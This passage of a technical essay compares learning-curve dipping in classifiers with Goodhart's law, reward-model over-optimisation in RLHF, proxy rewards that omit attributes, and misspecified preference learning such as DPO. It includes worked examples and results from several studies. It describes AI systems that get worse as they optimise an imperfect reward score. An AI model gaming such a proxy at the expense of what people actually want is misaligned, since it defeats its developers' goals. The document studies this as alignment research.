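Other researchers have built wrappers that force the learning curve of any method to be monotone. Loog and Viering describe one that trains a new classifier whenever more data arrive and replaces the current classifier only if the new one does significantly better on validation data. With high probability the error then never rises, although in experiments such learners sometimes improved more slowly. A later version needs no separate validation data, and Bousquet and colleagues proved that a suitable transformation makes any base learner for classification monotone. A monotone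 curve can't dip, but a wrapper around a dipping classifier mostly works by keeping the old classifier, and the error can level off well above that of the best classifier in the class.

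## Dipping as a case of optimising a proxy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an example. Marks normally reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure may raise their marks by cheating.

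Dipping looks like a small case of Goodhart's law that one can prove by arithmetic. The goal is a low error rate, the proxy is the surrogate loss, and with more data, training finds the proxy's optimum more precisely. The table compares dipping with reward over-optimisation, the law's best-studied case in machine learning, in which an AI system gets worse as training pushes an imperfect score higher.

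| | Dipping | Reward over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low error rate | Behaviour that people want |
| Proxy | Surrogate loss | Score from a reward function or model |
| Available options | Model class | Behaviours the system can learn |
| What grows along the curve | Number of training examples | Optimisation pressure on the proxy |
| What stays the same | Each fit is a full optimisation | The proxy |
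| What protects the goal early on | Sampling noise | Incomplete optimisation |

The two cases differ in the last three rows. Every point on a learning curve comes from minimising the training loss completely, so a small sample helps only because it gives a noisy estimate of the proxy. Stopping the optimisation early is not a substitute for a small sample. In the problem with one far point in a hundred, gradient descent from zero on unlimited data moves the weight in the wrong direction at the first step.

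The training loss is also a proxy for the expected surrogate loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law for this reason. More data closes the gap between training loss and expected loss, but not the gap between expected loss and error rate. The error rate can then rise if errors from the first gap had been offsetting errors from the second.

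A rising curve does not by itself show that the proxy is bad, because Loog and colleagues found rises even when training and evaluation use the same loss. In classification, unlike most settings where people invoke Goodhart's law, anyone with labelled examples can measure the goal directly.

### Reward models and optimisation pressure

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to score well on the reward model.

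Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far one can optimise a proxy before results on the true objective get worse. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored its answers with the gold one. For the optimisation, they used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

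The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the divergence.

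Ordinary noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An answer with a higher proxy score then still has a higher expected gold score, although the gain is smaller by the factor

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

Gao and colleagues blame overoptimisation of the reward model mainly on answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. A dip has a different cause, because it can occur even when the new objects come from the same distribution as the training examples.

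With a reward model of 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, which is also the opposite of a dip. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going over the same ones four times made no difference.

That study used models from the GPT-3 generation, and later work has extended it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure success and found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

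Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked more closely at the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they found the number of candidate answers, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak score grew roughly like √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain, but in both the peak score rises with more comparisons, with steeply diminishing returns.

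Their theory also gives a limit on how much optimisation the data can support. The allowed divergence should grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds only about 6.2 to it.

This is good evidence against a dip in their setting, but finding each peak required more gold scores than a developer would normally have. The theory's lower bound also uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average about whichever answers the optimised model chooses, so extra optimisation pressure can stop helping but can't do harm. The theory therefore doesn't describe a reward model whose form is wrong.

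### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simpler kind of flaw, in which a person cares about L attributes of the world but the system's objective includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources.

The paper's main example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

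Suppose that both rewarded attributes start at 1 and both omitted ones at 7, which uses the whole budget. If optimisation gradually shifts resources from the omitted pair to the rewarded pair, this happens:

| | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

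Optimising the proxy is helpful at first because the rewarded attributes are scarce. It becomes harmful once the omitted ones are scarcer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such losses can be unlimited. The theorem requires, roughly, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that some omitted attribute can fall very low. The recommender example doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, although they write that it does. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but resource use in the example depends on the square of each attribute, which grows again below zero. With this proxy, utility stops falling at 14.1.

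The turning point here comes from a trade-off, not from sampling noise. A restricted model class creates similar trade-offs between near and far points. But the surrogate loss includes every example, so a flexible enough model class can remove the trade-off by fitting all the groups at once. A larger budget would not do the same for the recommender, because its objective doesn't reward using any of the budget for diversity.

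One of their remedies is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, which in the example is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for the other two, so rewarding revenue and engagement makes sense. All four sensitivities are equal when every attribute is at 5, and someone who stops there gets the full utility of 20. The person has to check the world often enough to notice this, and the system must not change the world too quickly between checks.

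### When a proxy reward starts to hurt

Karwowski and colleagues asked how common these reversals are in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect the most reward. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then dropped.

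Their explanation is geometric. A policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points fill a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the total reward is a linear function on that region. Optimisation moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too, until the point reaches a side of the region and has to change direction.

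A triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 3) illustrates this. Let the true reward be x and the proxy be x + y. Starting from (0.25, 0.25), the path of steepest ascent on the proxy runs diagonally until it meets the slanted side at (1, 1), and the true reward rises from 0.25 to 1. The path then follows that side up to (0, 3), where the proxy reaches its maximum of 3 and the true reward falls to 0.

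The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × (the steepest possible gain).

In the triangle, the proxy rises by 1.41 per unit along the diagonal and by 0.45 per unit along the side. The angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1.0 and the rule stops at (1, 1), just before the true reward begins to fall. Continuing along the side would be safe if the angle were known to be less than 18 degrees.

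In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule guards against a drop for every possible true reward within the allowed angle, so it often stops when the actual one would have kept rising. If the assumed bound on the angle is too small, the rule no longer guarantees this protection.

These drops have a different cause from a dip, because Karwowski and colleagues computed each policy from a fully known environment, with no training sample whose noise could help. But constraints play a similar role in both. The proxy and the goal agree while there is room to improve both, and they conflict at the limit of what the system can do, much as a calibrated loss conflicts with the error rate only when the model class is restricted.

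### Preference learning with a wrong model

The closest parallel to dipping is in the way people fit models to comparisons. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a reward r and that answer i beats answer j with probability

σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood is a form of logistic regression, so all the earlier worries about misspecification apply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same likelihood but does not fit a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) as the reward of answer a, where π(a) is the probability that the new language model gives the answer, π₀(a) is the original model's probability, and β is a positive constant.

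Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that with unlimited comparisons, DPO picks the available reward closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighting each pair of answers by how often people compared it. If the language model can't represent the true reward, the result can be worse than no training.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely, so the expected reward is 2. Raising θ makes A more likely than C, but it also makes B, the best answer, the least likely. DPO raises θ if enough of the comparisons are between A and C, because A usually beats C. If the other two pairs split the rest equally, this takes more than about 65% of the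 comparisons.

Gopalan and colleagues consider only the limit of unlimited data, but the example also produces a dip. Take β = 1 and suppose that every comparison is between A and C. A wins with probability 0.731, and the fitted θ is the logarithm of A's wins divided by C's. Averaging the expected reward over all possible samples gives:

| Comparisons | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 |
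| 1 | 2.269 |
| 3 | 2.003 |
| 10 | 1.896 |
| 100 | 1.850 |
| unlimited | 1.845 |

With a single comparison, C wins 27% of the time. The fit then puts all its probability on B, which is the best answer even though it has not been compared with anything. As the sample grows, such lucky fits become rare and θ settles at 1, which is almost exactly the worst value in the model class. Restricting θ to between −1 and 1 rules out the extreme fits from tiny samples, but the average still falls, from 2.000 with one comparison to 1.845.

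The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty limits the offsets to those that would not change the ideal RLHF solution. In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. On history questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6%. Misspecification may explain this drop, but the training data also differed from the test questions, and the experiment did not vary the number of comparisons.

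Other recent work doesn't supply the missing learning curve. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO respond differently to different kinds of misspecification, with experiments on small models. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature, and finds that harder optimisation can let the spurious feature dominate, which is again an effect of optimisation pressure and not of sample size. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) did vary the amount of data, but found no significant difference in DPO's score on one measure of instruction following, which was 80.6 with 5,000 pairs, 80.9 with 15,000 and 80.3 with 20,000.

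None of these studies shows that more preference data of the same kind makes a language model lastingly worse. The nearest published case is in *AnyRank* (2026), which compares three artificial robot policies. One scores 1 in 30% of trials and 0 in the rest, another scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, and a steady one scores 0.8 or 0.9 every time. The steady policy has the highest average, 0.85, but it loses 70% of its comparisons with the policy that averages 0.7. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks it second, and more data only increases the statistical confidence in this order. A single comparison would rank the top two policies correctly 30% of the time, but a large sample almost never does.

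### What a more expressive model can repair

No single remedy works for all of these examples. In the three-answer problem, a model with a separate parameter for each answer could represent the true rewards, and it would learn the right preferences from enough comparisons of every pair. In classification, a rich enough model class gives the same protection when the loss is calibrated. This is consistent with the results of Yan and colleagues, who found almost no dips among the flexible methods they tested. For ordinary classification with large modern models, dipping is probably more useful as a warning about objectives than for predicting what more data will do.

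Language models are also very flexible, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that these models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. The flat DPO scores above are too coarse to show how much this matters in practice, which remains an open question.

A more flexible model does not help if the data do not measure the goal. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study what happens when users disagree and developers fit one Bradley–Terry model to all of them. Suppose that 60% of users get a utility of 0.2 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B. If users prefer A to B with probability σ(10 × the difference in utility), A still wins 52.8% of comparisons, because a vote records which answer a user prefers but little about how strongly.

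A reward model can fit this win rate perfectly. If the developers choose whichever answer wins more comparisons, the expected utility still falls steadily with more data, from 0.25 with one comparison to 0.20 with 101, 0.13 with 1,001 and 0.12 in the limit. The model's form does not cause this decline, so a larger model would not prevent it.

Changing the training objective can help, but only up to a point. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the utility a method delivers with unlimited comparisons. If β is now the factor that multiplies utility differences in the choice probabilities (10 in the example), RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, reduces this to about β/2. But when each user contributes only one comparison,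 no method can do better than about β/2. Reducing distortion further would require a different kind of data, such as information about how strongly each user prefers one answer to another.
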